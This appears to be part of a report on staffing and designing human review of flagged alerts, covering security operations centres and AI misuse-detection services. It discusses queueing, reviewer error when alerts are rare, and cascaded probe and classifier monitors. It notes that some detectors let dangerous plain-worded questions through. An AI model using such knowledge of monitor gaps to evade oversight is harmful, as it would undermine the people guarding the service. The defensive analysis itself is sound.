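The same formula can give the average wait from the number of cases in the queue, which is often easier to get. If the invented service's queue stays at around 200 cases, at 420.4 cases per hour, the average wait is 200 / 420.4 hours, or nearly half an hour.

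A shortcut called square-root staffing gives a reasonable team size without the full formula:

c = a + β√a

The number of open cases fluctuates randomly by about the square root of the load, and β sets how much of that variation the team can handle. With β = 1, the invented service needs 21.0 + 4.6 = 25.6 reviewers, rounded up to 26, and about one case in five has to wait.

Because spare capacity grows with the square root of the load, larger teams need proportionally less of it. At β = 1, a load of 1 needs 2 reviewers (100% more than the load), a load of 21 needs 26 (24% more), and a load of 210 needs 225 (7% more). A large team that shares one queue can therefore be busy nearly all the time and still respond quickly. With the 22 reviewers at 96% utilisation, alerts wait less than two and a half minutes on average. With a single, equally busy reviewer, they would wait more than an hour.

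### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C is exact only when traffic is steady, cases arrive independently, and handling times follow one common pattern, with many short cases and a few long ones. Real handling times can vary more. With the mixture of 30-second and 20-minute cases, waits would be about three times the Erlang C estimate at the same load.

Waits grow even longer when alerts arrive in bunches. If they come in bunches of 20 and the system doesn't group each bunch into one case, the average wait rises to roughly half an hour with 22 reviewers and about 4 minutes with 26. Expel, a security company, warns in its explainer *What “I Love Lucy” teaches us about SOC performance* that managers who meet a surge by asking everyone to work harder raise utilisation, which makes the team less able to cope with the next variation in workload.

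The number of reviewers needed also varies through the day. The square-root rule gives 49 reviewers for the busiest hour, with 840 alerts, and 8 for the quietest, with 105. A constant team of 26 would fall behind during the day and catch up at night. Expel's *Performance SOC metrics, part 1* describes the remedy, which is to track when alerts arrive and put more analysts on the busiest shifts.

Makhijani and colleagues concluded that formulas of this kind could not give them precise estimates for Facebook. Arrival rates and staffing change over time, the system doesn't always have enough reviewers for its load, and the harm from a delay depends on how many people see a post and how severe it is, which nobody knows until someone reviews it. They therefore built QUEST, a simulator that replays past cases with their actual handling times and each reviewer's log-in times and skills. It also reproduces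 cases that move between queues or return to one later. A planner can change the staffing or the rules and compare the results.

In one example, reviewers in Texas had 1,660 hours available for 1,601 hours of work, and the average case took 189 seconds from arrival to decision. Giving the same reviewers another queue raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time rose about sevenfold, to 1,343 seconds, because the reviewers' spare time had shrunk from 59 hours to 7. This increase is close to what Erlang's formula would suggest.

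### Too few reviewers

With 20 reviewers, the invented service can finish 9,600 cases a day but receives 10,090, so the backlog grows by 490 cases a day. The backlog may go unnoticed at first, because a case that arrives at the end of the first day waits only an hour and a quarter. After a week, the wait is more than 8 hours. After 30 days, 14,700 cases are waiting, and a new case waits 37 hours.

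Hiring the two missing people stops the backlog from growing but shrinks it only slowly. Twenty-two reviewers have a spare capacity of 19.6 cases an hour, so they would need another month to clear 14,700 cases, while twenty-six reviewers would need about six days.

Even a well-staffed team can fall behind for a while. Suppose a faulty detector update doubles f for six hours while 26 reviewers are on duty:

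1. About 837 cases an hour arrive, and the team can finish 520.
2. The backlog grows by 317 cases an hour, and reaches about 1,900 after six hours.
3. Someone reverses the update, and arrivals fall back to 420 an hour.
4. The team's spare capacity is again about 100 cases an hour, so clearing the backlog takes about 19 hours.

The six-hour fault therefore affects reviewers for 25 hours. With 22 reviewers, the backlog would reach about 2,400 cases and take five days to clear. To keep up during the burst, the service would need 42 reviewers, which is hard to justify for a rare event. It makes more sense for people to have other work that they can drop during a burst.

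The simulation by Shah and colleagues shows how much such a reserve can help. It models three security operations centres of one organisation, with 10, 15 and 15 analysts. Analysts take randomly arriving alerts in order of arrival. They spend 80% of their time on alerts and the rest on training, reports and updating alert signatures. This leaves the first centre able to handle 1,920 alerts an hour, and it receives 1,915, a utilisation of 99.7%. Shah and colleagues chose staffing this tight because, they write, idle analysts are "not customary" in such centres.

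The accepted time from arrival to decision is half an hour to an hour, depending on the centre. At the second centre, 2,872 alerts arrive an hour and the target is half an hour, so by Little's law about 1,436 alerts should be in the system, close to the 1,440 that Shah and colleagues give. At the first centre, the one-hour target implies about 1,900 alerts, but they give 1,175.

One of the surges raises arrivals by 30% for eight hours, which adds about 4,600 alerts at the first centre. The analysts can normally handle only five more alerts an hour than arrive, so they would need more than five weeks to clear the extra alerts. If they drop their other work until the backlog is gone, they can handle 2,400 alerts an hour. Only about 700 alerts then pile up, and the analysts clear them within an hour and a half after the surge ends.

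Shah and colleagues mainly studied when an overloaded centre should pass alerts to the others. They simulated 14-day periods with an average of seven disruptions, including surges, a 12-hour failure of the link to the sensors, and a new vulnerability that made alerts take five times as long. They compared simple rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which transfers help later.

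In the example they describe in detail, one rule sent alerts to another centre whenever a centre fell too far behind. The centres ended up sending work back and forth, and delays at all three exceeded the acceptable limit. Making the two queues equally long did no better. The learned policy moved fewer alerts at a time but more often, and delays at the three centres rose together. They still approached the limit by the end, because the disruptions had brought in more alerts than the three centres combined could handle. Better sharing can prevent one centre from failing while another has time to spare, but it doesn't add reviewers. The comparison is entirely simulated, and the researchers chose the staffing and the disruptions.

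### Which case comes next

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, an urgent case waits as long as any other. An attack that the detector flags at the end of the six-hour burst waits behind about 1,900 cases, which take 26 reviewers 3 hours 40 minutes to clear. If it can go to the front of the queue, it waits only for the next reviewer to finish, about 7 seconds on average with 26 people working on 3-minute cases.

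Prioritizing urgent cases also works at normal load. Suppose the service has 22 reviewers and marks a tenth of its cases as urgent. Urgent cases then wait 7 seconds on average and the rest wait 2 minutes 37 seconds. The overall average is still 2 minutes 22 seconds, because changing the order doesn't add capacity. Priority adds little to the other cases' wait as long as few cases are urgent and the team can keep up. With 20 reviewers, the shortage of 490 cases a day would consist entirely of cases without priority, and some of them might never reach a reviewer.

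Deadlines protect ordinary cases from waiting forever. Facebook sets an upper limit on the time from arrival to decision for many kinds of case. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that combines a deadline with urgency:

priority = estimated probability that the case will escalate + α × a term that grows with waiting time

With a small α, reviewers reach likely escalations quickly and miss more deadlines on other cases. With a large α, they miss fewer deadlines but take longer over the escalations. The operator has to choose between the two, and a simulation can show the exchange rate. (Makhijani and colleagues used simulated data for their graphs and disguised the scales, so only the directions mean anything.)

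Cases can be ranked by both importance and handling time. When Facebook wants reviewers to cover widely seen posts, it multiplies each post's predicted views by a weight for its topic. Another option, Smith's rule, ranks cases by the value of a review divided by the time it takes, so a reviewer handles a 30-second case before an equally important 20-minute one. Because cases differ in length, this can reduce the average wait, which simple priority cannot do.

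Makhijani and colleagues also compared strict ranking with fixed shares. They divided 51 queues into three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable cases in A and C. Under strict ranking, reviewers finished A before starting B, and B before C. Under fixed shares, 40% of reviewers' requests for work went to B and 60% to A and C together. Strict ranking reached A's cases sooner, and it produced more value when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, fixed shares did better, because some valuable cases in C no longer had to wait for all of B. The best rule depends on how short-staffed the operator is, and may change during a burst.

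Every priority rule relies on information available before anyone reads the case. A real attack that gets a low score waits longer than it would if reviewers took cases in order of arrival.

### Languages and specialists

The calculations so far assume that any reviewer can take any case. At Facebook, reviewers can take only cases that match their skills, such as knowledge of a language, and the system transfers a case if nobody assigned to its queue can handle it.

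Dividing a team this way loses much of the advantage of size. Suppose the invented service's cases fall equally into ten languages and each reviewer speaks one of them. Each language then has an offered load of 2.1. With three reviewers per language, 30 in all, cases wait an average of 99 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for 26 reviewers who can take any case. Four reviewers per language would cut the wait to 19 seconds but require 40 reviewers.

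Staffing is harder for a rare language. If it accounts for 1% of cases, about four arrive an hour, which keeps one reviewer busy for a fifth of the time. Covering it around the clock still takes one person on every shift, or six employees. If the operator covers only one eight-hour shift, a case that arrives just after the shift ends waits 16 hours, even though the average wait across the whole service is very short. An operator should therefore check waits separately for each queue.

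Teams also divide the work by expertise. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes an operations centre where junior analysts look at every alert first. They dismiss the ones without a successful attack and pass the others to a more experienced analyst. The centre had seven permanent employees, four of them in security monitoring, and recruited two to nine student interns each semester as junior analysts.

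The second level can easily take as much work as the first. If reviewers at the invented service passed on 5% of cases and a specialist spent an hour on each, that would add another 504 hours a day. Specialists also have their own queue, so needless referrals delay the serious ones, as *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) points out. Hiring more experienced people for the first level could reduce such referrals, but it costs more. *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2019) treats the mix of expertise as something an operator has to choose together with speed and budget.

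### Cases that nobody reads

An operator with too few reviewers can stop the backlog from growing by closing some cases unread. With 20 reviewers, the invented service would have to close 490 cases a day unread, or 4.9% of those flagged. If it chose them at random, they would include about four of the 90 attacks flagged each day, and the service would miss those attacks even though the detector had caught them. The service should record these cases separately from the ones a reviewer judged harmless, or the shortage of reviewers will look like a high rate of false alerts.

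A time limit is a poor way to choose which cases go unread. Suppose the system closes every case after 24 hours and reviewers work in order of arrival. The backlog grows for about three weeks, until the wait reaches 24 hours. After that, reviewers open only cases that are almost 24 hours old, and the system still closes 490 a day unread. If reviewers took the newest case first, just as many would go unread, but most of the cases they opened would be minutes old.

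It is better to choose alerts by the likely benefit of reviewing them. In *A Two-Step Approach to Optimal Selection of Alerts for Investigation*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2019) treat this choice as an optimisation problem that arises when alerts need more analyst time than is available. Ganesan and colleagues had earlier addressed the same shortage through staffing, by scheduling analysts so that as few alerts as possible remained unread at the end of each shift.

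Lykouris and Weng studied when an automatic system should send a case to a person. In their mathematical model, posts of different types arrive over time, and the number of reviewers changes. For each post, the system decides whether to keep or remove it for now and whether to queue it for review. It also decides which waiting post a free reviewer gets. The harm from a wrong automatic decision builds up for as long as people would see the post.

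Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds to keep posts with a low harm score, remove those with a high one, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores the length of the queue. Reviewers are overwhelmed when many borderline posts arrive at once, and sit idle when few arrive, although they could be catching mistakes among the other posts. Fixed thresholds also ignore how uncertain each score is. The system may be quite sure that one type of post is mildly harmful, while another type, whose average harm is further from the middle, includes both harmless and very harmful posts. Reviewing the second type can prevent more errors.

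Their own rule, BACID, compares the benefit of a review with the congestion it causes:

1. Estimate the expected harm per hour if the system keeps the post, and if it removes it. Take the smaller of the two, since the system would choose that option without a reviewer.
2. Multiply by the number of hours for which people would see the post, and by a weight that the operator sets.
3. Send the post for review if the result is larger than the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

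For example, a post with an expected harm of 0.2 units an hour, a lifetime of 24 hours and a weight of 10 scores 48 (0.2 × 24 × 10), so it enters the queue only if fewer than 48 similar posts are waiting. The standard for admission automatically rises as the queue grows and falls as it shrinks. A free reviewer gets a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

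Lykouris and Weng proved an upper limit on how much the average loss from this rule can exceed that of an ideal benchmark facing the same shortage of reviewers. The limit grows with the square root of the maximum lifetime of posts, so if posts stay relevant 100 times longer, it rises tenfold, whereas the loss from relying only on the AI or only on people can rise a hundredfold. In their simulations, BACID also did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. These results are about a model and don't include a test on a real platform.

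A second version of the rule is for systems that learn from reviewers' decisions. Such a system can't correct its errors on a certain type of post if it never sends that type to a reviewer. The second version therefore sends some uncertain posts for review mainly to learn from them. It puts these posts ahead of the others but allows only one in the queue at a time, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. Both versions assume that a reviewer who opens a post always recognises how harmful it is.

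## How well do people judge alerts when most are false?

The staffing calculations assume that reviewers judge every alert they open correctly. In practice, reviewers make mistakes, and the share of false alerts in the queue affects which mistakes they make. That share is hard to measure, partly because people who work with alerts mean different things by "false".

### What counts as a false alert

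Security analysts often say that 99% of their alerts are false. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, and the number in their title, *99% False Positives*, is one analyst's impression rather than a count. They also surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 of whom agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. Among those who gave their own numbers, one found an actual threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

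The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security has happened, from "benign triggers". In a benign trigger, the detector has correctly found what it was designed to find, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. The boundary can be unclear. One customer sells furniture called a "drop table", and every sale raises an alert because attackers use a database command with the same name. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers.

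There are also alerts on real attacks that fail. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), counted these separately at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has over 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. Its network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. The researchers sorted 14.4 million of them, from December 2020 to July 2022, by cause:

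| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

About one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. Of these 1,114 alerts, 1,101 came from a single break-in, after which the attacker used the hijacked server to attack other computers. The other 13 came from two other attacks.

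Nearly all the failed attacks were network scans, in which someone probes many addresses for a weakness. Counting them as attacks raises precision from 0.008% to at least 27% without any change to the detector. Anyone quoting a share of false alerts therefore has to say how failed attacks were counted.

The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts from security tests by outside firms and 2.6 million notices that mostly reported logging failures. Sorting them took a lot of manual work. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. Detector errors in the narrow sense must be among the unknown alerts, so they make up at most 24% of the total.

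Nobody could have read all these alerts, because even a quiet day's 24,000 would take 100 hours at 15 seconds each. The mix of alerts that reviewers see depends on what the system removes first, so it can be quite different from the mix in the detector's log.

The same distinctions apply to an AI service. If a detector looks for questions about nerve agents, a toxicologist's question about them is a benign trigger. A novelist's murder scene that the detector mistakes for such a question is a false alarm. Both requests are harmless, so both count as false alerts in the calculations for the invented service. An alert on a jailbreak attempt is a true alert even if the model refuses, because the attempt is still an attack.

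### An experiment with two shares of false alerts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether people judge alerts worse when more of them are false. It uses "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false.

Fifty-two people, mostly students with little security experience, were recruited at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in autumn 2019. One was excluded for failing an attention check. Participants played a junior analyst who either escalates an alert to a senior colleague or dismisses it. Every alert was about "impossible travel", when one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins.

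*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) gives examples of true and false alerts. In a true alert, someone logged in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both times through an ordinary telecom provider. In a false one, the logins came from London and Miami within an hour, but the Miami login came from a mobile phone, which can connect through its home country while its owner is travelling.

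Participants had a playbook with travel times and advice. Each practised on five alerts, then judged 50 more in the main task. Half of those 50 were false for 25 participants, and 43 (86%) were false for the other 26. Nobody told participants what share of the alerts would be false, or whether their answers in the main task were right.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated (sensitivity), median | 83% | 86% |
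| True alerts escalated (sensitivity), mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were true (precision), median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. Participants in both groups were equally confident in their answers and found the task about equally demanding.

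Most of the drop in precision comes from the mix of alerts rather than from worse judgement. Participants whose queue had equal numbers of true and false alerts escalated four true alerts for every false one, a precision of 80%. If they had escalated the same share of each kind from a queue of 7 true alerts and 43 false ones, the ratio would have been 4 × 7/43, or about 0.65 to 1, which is a precision of 39%. The participants who saw that mix had a median precision of 33% and a mean of 42%.

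When most alerts are false, the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of how well people judge them, just as accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. Someone in the second group who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 86% of the time, ten percentage points above the group's average.

Participants took 15.6 seconds per alert when half were false and 21.4 seconds when most were. A 37% increase would raise the invented service's daily review time from 504 hours to about 690. But the difference may be due to who was in each group. According to Roden's thesis, which appears to describe the same sessions, a mistake put all 20 students from one class into the 50% group. Most of the people who had volunteered outside class were in the other group, and volunteers averaged 23.6 minutes, compared with 16.7 for all participants.

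The result for sensitivity depends on which answer key is used. The thesis counts two of the second group's 50 alerts as true, which gives a false alarm rate of 96%, while the later key counts seven. By the thesis's count, this group escalated 98% of true alerts, compared with 84% in the group with a 50% false alarm rate. Roden concluded that a high share of false alerts might help people notice attacks. With the later key, the advantage disappears. The group had so few true alerts that relabelling five changed the conclusion.

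Even if reviewers' skill stays the same, their results will be much worse in a queue like the invented service's, where about one alert in 112 is an attack. Suppose reviewers recognise 78% of attacks and are four times as likely to escalate an attack as a harmless request. They would escalate 70 of the day's 90 flagged attacks along with about 1,950 harmless requests, for a precision of 3.5%. They would also dismiss 20 attacks that the detector had caught, in addition to the 10 it missed.

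Professionals may do better than students. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of the security operations centre that had raised them. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. We can't tell from the 83% how many real problems they would have missed.

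*False alarms and incorrect rejections in an information security center* examined 45,142 decisions by operators at a bank. When incidents made up a larger share of events, operators more often mistook harmless events for incidents. The study found no such correlation for missed incidents, and the experiment likewise did not show more misses when attacks were rarer. The correlation with false alarms may not be causal, because an attack that raises the share of incidents may also make operators busier and more suspicious, and either could explain the extra false alarms.

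### The cry-wolf effect

There are two reasons to expect mistakes when most alerts are false. People may stop trusting the detector and ignore its alerts, which is the cry-wolf effect. They may also read each alert and still overlook the rare attack, which is the low-prevalence effect. Better information about the detector's reliability could help with distrust, but it won't help a reviewer who overlooks attacks despite reading every alert.

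Layman and Roden review earlier experiments on distrust. When researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, the operators responded to about that share of the alarms. Matching the rate this way is a poor strategy for someone who can't check an alarm and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the alarm is right 75% of the time, always responding is correct 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of alarms is correct only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

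If reviewers at the invented service had this habit, they would open a random 0.9% of alerts, matching the detector's precision. That is about 90 alerts a day, in which reviewers would find, on average, fewer than one of the 90 flagged attacks. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in those experiments faced an alarm that was wrong 99% of the time.

People respond very differently to alarms when they can check them. In the same experiments, people who had no way to confirm an alarm tended to respond to all alarms or to none. Those who could check an alarm checked more often, and took longer, when they knew it was unreliable. The extra time in Layman and Roden's experiment fits this pattern, although their participants had to work out for themselves how reliable the alerts were.

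The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target is often cited as an example of an ignored alert. Alahmadi et al. recount that a new detection tool found the attackers' malware and a security team in Bangalore passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The account doesn't establish why they didn't act, though distrust of the alert is a plausible explanation.

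Reviewers who distrust a detector can also escalate too many of its alerts. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on many doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or having to pay fines. A reviewer who is blamed only for missed attacks has good reason to escalate even doubtful alarms.

### The low-prevalence effect

Experiments on visual search show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that a display contained no tool when tools were rare.

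Part of the explanation is that people stop looking sooner, and part is that they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Wanting stronger evidence can be reasonable. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should escalate an alert when

P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | harmless) > (false alerts / true alerts) × (cost of a needless escalation / cost of a missed attack)

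If half of the alerts are attacks and both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1. At the invented service, with the mistakes still equally bad, it would be about 111, so a reviewer should dismiss anything that is not very clearly an attack. If a missed attack is 111 times as bad as a needless escalation, the right-hand side is 1 again. The shift toward dismissing alerts is harmful when missed attacks are much worse than needless escalations but reviewers still treat them as equally bad.

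Some misses in the laboratory are slips, because people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start to do it automatically. When later researchers let participants correct their last answer, the participants caught some of these slips. Layman and Roden's participants could change any answer, but only four did so, on 10 of 2,704 decisions. Slips were probably not a big problem in that study, or participants didn't notice them.

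The effect has also appeared in a security task. In a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, discussed by Layman and Roden, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%, and accuracy fell more steeply as attacks became rarer. At 1%, each participant saw only three attacks, so one mistake could change an individual's score by a third.

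In *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), Speed, Wheeler and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, tried to reproduce the effect with security alarms. They showed people videos of a fence whose alarm might have been set off by an attacker, an animal or the weather. Attackers appeared in 500, 100, 10 or one of 1,000 videos. Participants became more inclined to answer "no threat" as attackers became rarer. But the study had only 12 participants, none of them professional guards, and the videos were too easy, so it is weak evidence about actual miss rates.

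People are also more likely to miss a rare kind of target, even when other kinds are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a baggage-screening game. Of its 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found the same tendency when people searched for two targets at once, one more common than the other. Reviewers who see account theft every day could therefore still miss a rare attempt to get help with a weapon.

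People are more likely to miss rare targets when the targets are vaguely defined. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and broader categories. When the categories were the rarer targets, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. "Dangerous biological advice" is more like a category than a specific object, so reviewers may need concrete examples of it as well as a written rule.

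### Why feedback matters

Layman and Roden found no significant change in misses, whereas Wolfe and colleagues found a large one. Feedback may explain part of the difference. In a conference poster, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. Participants who learned after each display whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, misses didn't reliably change, but participants reported more targets that weren't there.

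Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing something and start counting more things as targets. Layman and Roden gave no feedback in the main task, which fits the unchanged sensitivity. The extra false reports that Cox's explanation implies fit less well, because in Roden's version of the data, participants with mostly false alerts dismissed 74% of the false ones, slightly more than the 68% in the 50% group.

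Real reviewers often get feedback on only one kind of mistake. A senior colleague sends back the harmless requests they escalate, but they may never find out about an attack they dismissed. If reviewers learn from feedback as Cox's participants did, those who keep hearing that their escalations were wrong would probably escalate less. No experiment described here tested this directly.

### Overridden warnings in hospitals

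Hospitals have similar problems with alarms. Bedside monitors sound when a sensor slips, and prescribing software warns of possible drug interactions that a doctor has already considered. Doctors can usually override these warnings, but a high override rate doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention, because they may have already considered the interactions.

The same override rate can come from very good or very bad judgement. Suppose prescribing software gives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 should change the prescription. A perfect doctor follows those 50 and overrides the other 950, or 95%. A doctor who overrides 95% of warnings at random ignores 47 or 48 of the 50 important ones. Repeated warnings also raise the rate. If the software gives the same warning each time a patient renews a drug they have tolerated for years, the doctor is right to override it every time.

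The same is true of dismissals at the invented service. A perfect reviewer would dismiss 99.1% of alerts, and a manager who tried to lower that share would only create needless escalations. The override rate becomes useful once someone knows which warnings were correct.

According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Mammograms show cancer in about 0.5% to 1% of cases, close to the 0.9% of the invented service's alerts that are attacks.

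The 30% figure itself doesn't transfer to reviewing alerts, because a radiologist looks for a faint shape in an image, while a reviewer reads a conversation whose author may be hiding its purpose. Drug warnings are different too, because they interrupt a doctor who is doing something else, whereas judging alerts is a reviewer's main task.

### Remedies

The best way to find out how many attacks reviewers miss is to add test cases with known answers to their queue. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts works poorly when attacks are rare. If the invented service's reviewers dismiss 20 attacks and about 8,050 harmless requests a day, a sample of 500 dismissals contains only one or two attacks. By adding about 320 known attacks to the queue, the service could measure a miss rate of 30% to within five percentage points. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each would take 16 hours, which the service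 could spread over any number of days.

Test cases could also make attacks less rare in the queue, but this would take more review work. To raise the share of attacks from 0.9% to 10%, the service would have to add about 1,020 test cases a day, or 10% more work. Reaching 50% would nearly double the workload. The tests should include the rarest kinds of attack, because people are most likely to overlook those. They also have to look like real cases, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

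The evidence that this improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises earlier attempts by Wolfe's group to make people miss fewer rare targets. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, nor did mixing in other, more common targets. Only short bursts with many targets and feedback helped, but they also caused more false alarms. At the invented service, specialists would get 100 more cases a day for each extra percentage point of harmless requests that reviewers escalate.

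Training may reduce this effect. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, cited by Layman and Roden, some participants practised on a set of alerts in which 52% were attacks, and others on a set with 12%. Both groups then judged a set with 32%. Those who had practised on the 52% set recognised more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A service could give new reviewers many examples of attacks before they start on the real queue, without adding to the queue. It is unknown how long the benefit would last when 99% of alerts are false.

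A second reader should help if the two readers make different mistakes. If each misses 22% of attacks independently and either can escalate a case, together they miss about 5%. They also escalate more harmless requests, about 36% if each escalates 20%, and the review time doubles. But their mistakes aren't independent if both miss attacks because they expect harmless requests. Having two people search together was one of the measures that failed in the experiments by Wolfe's group.

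Senior analysts who see only the alerts that junior analysts escalate can filter out needless escalations, but they can't catch attacks that junior analysts dismissed. They would need to review dismissed alerts too, and it makes sense to start with the riskiest categories.

Rotation might reduce fatigue, but less evidence supports it. Layman and Roden's participants decided faster as the session went on, which could be due to fatigue or practice, and all finished within an hour. Rest doesn't make attacks more common, so it may not reduce misses caused by their rarity. Moving people between queues can also waste what they have learned. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the specific network mattered more for correct decisions than general expertise. Switching between reviewing and other work in the same area would preserve more of that knowledge.

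Explaining each alert could help reviewers check it instead of guessing how much to trust the detector. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alarms be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. They based this on interviews and didn't test whether such alarms improve decisions.

Context may be the most useful part of an alert. One interviewee described a team that investigated a large amount of unusual network traffic, then learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. A note about the change would have saved that work. For an AI service, useful context might be the customer's line of business, the surrounding conversation and earlier decisions about the same account.

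A detector's explanation can also be wrong, and if it is convincing, it could lead a reviewer to the wrong decision. An operator should therefore test explanations on cases with known answers, including some where the detector is mistaken, and count missed attacks and needless escalations separately. Asking reviewers whether the explanations helped isn't enough. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, people often made the right decision without being able to justify it, so their account of what influenced them may not be reliable.

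## How can the load be cut before it reaches people?

Reviewers at the invented service spend 504 hours a day checking 10,090 alerts to find 90 attacks, which is 5.6 hours per attack. An operator can cut that work by checking alerts with a second detector, merging them, closing some without review, or letting software act on them. Most of these methods miss some attacks that the first detector caught, so the operator has to compare the hours saved with the attacks missed.

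### Adding a second detector

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything and a more accurate one sees only what the cheap one flags. Suppose the invented service adds a second detector that removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones:

| Per day | One detector | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 10,000 | 500 |
| True alerts | 90 | 85.5 |
| All alerts | 10,090 | 586 |
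| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |
| Reviewer hours | 504 | 29 |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 14.5 |

Two reviewers on duty around the clock can handle the new queue, with an average wait of 1 minute 47 seconds. That takes 12 employees before allowing for leave, compared with 124 for the 22 reviewers previously needed on duty. Review time per attack falls to about 21 minutes, but the service misses 4.5 more attacks a day.

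The rates of the two stages multiply:

f = f₁ × f₂

1 − m = (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here f₂ and m₂ are the second detector's error rates on requests that the first has already flagged. Measuring f₂ on ordinary traffic will probably give a number that is much too low, because a harmless request that one detector wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. An f₂ of 0.1% would leave 10 of the first detector's 10,000 false alerts, while an f₂ of 5% leaves 500.

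The formula for m also shows that a cascade can't catch more attacks than its first stage does. But the first stage can flag a lot of traffic, because sending a request to another program uses only computing time. Suppose the service lowers its first threshold so that it flags 5% of harmless requests and misses 1% of attacks. About 500,000 harmless requests a day then go to the second detector. If that detector clears 99.9% of them and flags 95% of the attacks it receives, reviewers get 500 false alerts and 94 true ones. The workload is about the same as in the table, but the service now misses 6 attacks a day, fewer than with the original detector alone.

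### What a cascade costs to run

Running the best available detector on every request would be simpler. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that, in tests from January and February 2025, general-purpose language models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful did better than specialised products. Some of those products flagged anything written in a known jailbreak format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but let through dangerous questions written in plain words. A commenter replied that the amount of computing matters a great deal when a monitor has to read every query, since using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles it.

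A cascade runs the expensive detector on only a share p of requests. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, gives the average cost per request as

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and the expensive detector. The cascade is cheaper than running the expensive detector on everything as long as p is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

The lighter detector in a cascade can still account for most of the compute, because it processes all the traffic. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the lighter classifier used a third as much compute as the heavier one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what the heavier classifier would use alone, and the lighter one accounted for 77% of that total.

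They then replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the monitored model has already computed. In their example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The first stage then adds almost no computation, so the total used for monitoring depends almost entirely on how much traffic that stage escalates.

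### Anthropic's production system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, works as follows:

1. The probe scores the conversation while the model writes its answer. It averages the score over recent tokens, so one odd word doesn't cause an escalation.
2. If the average exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
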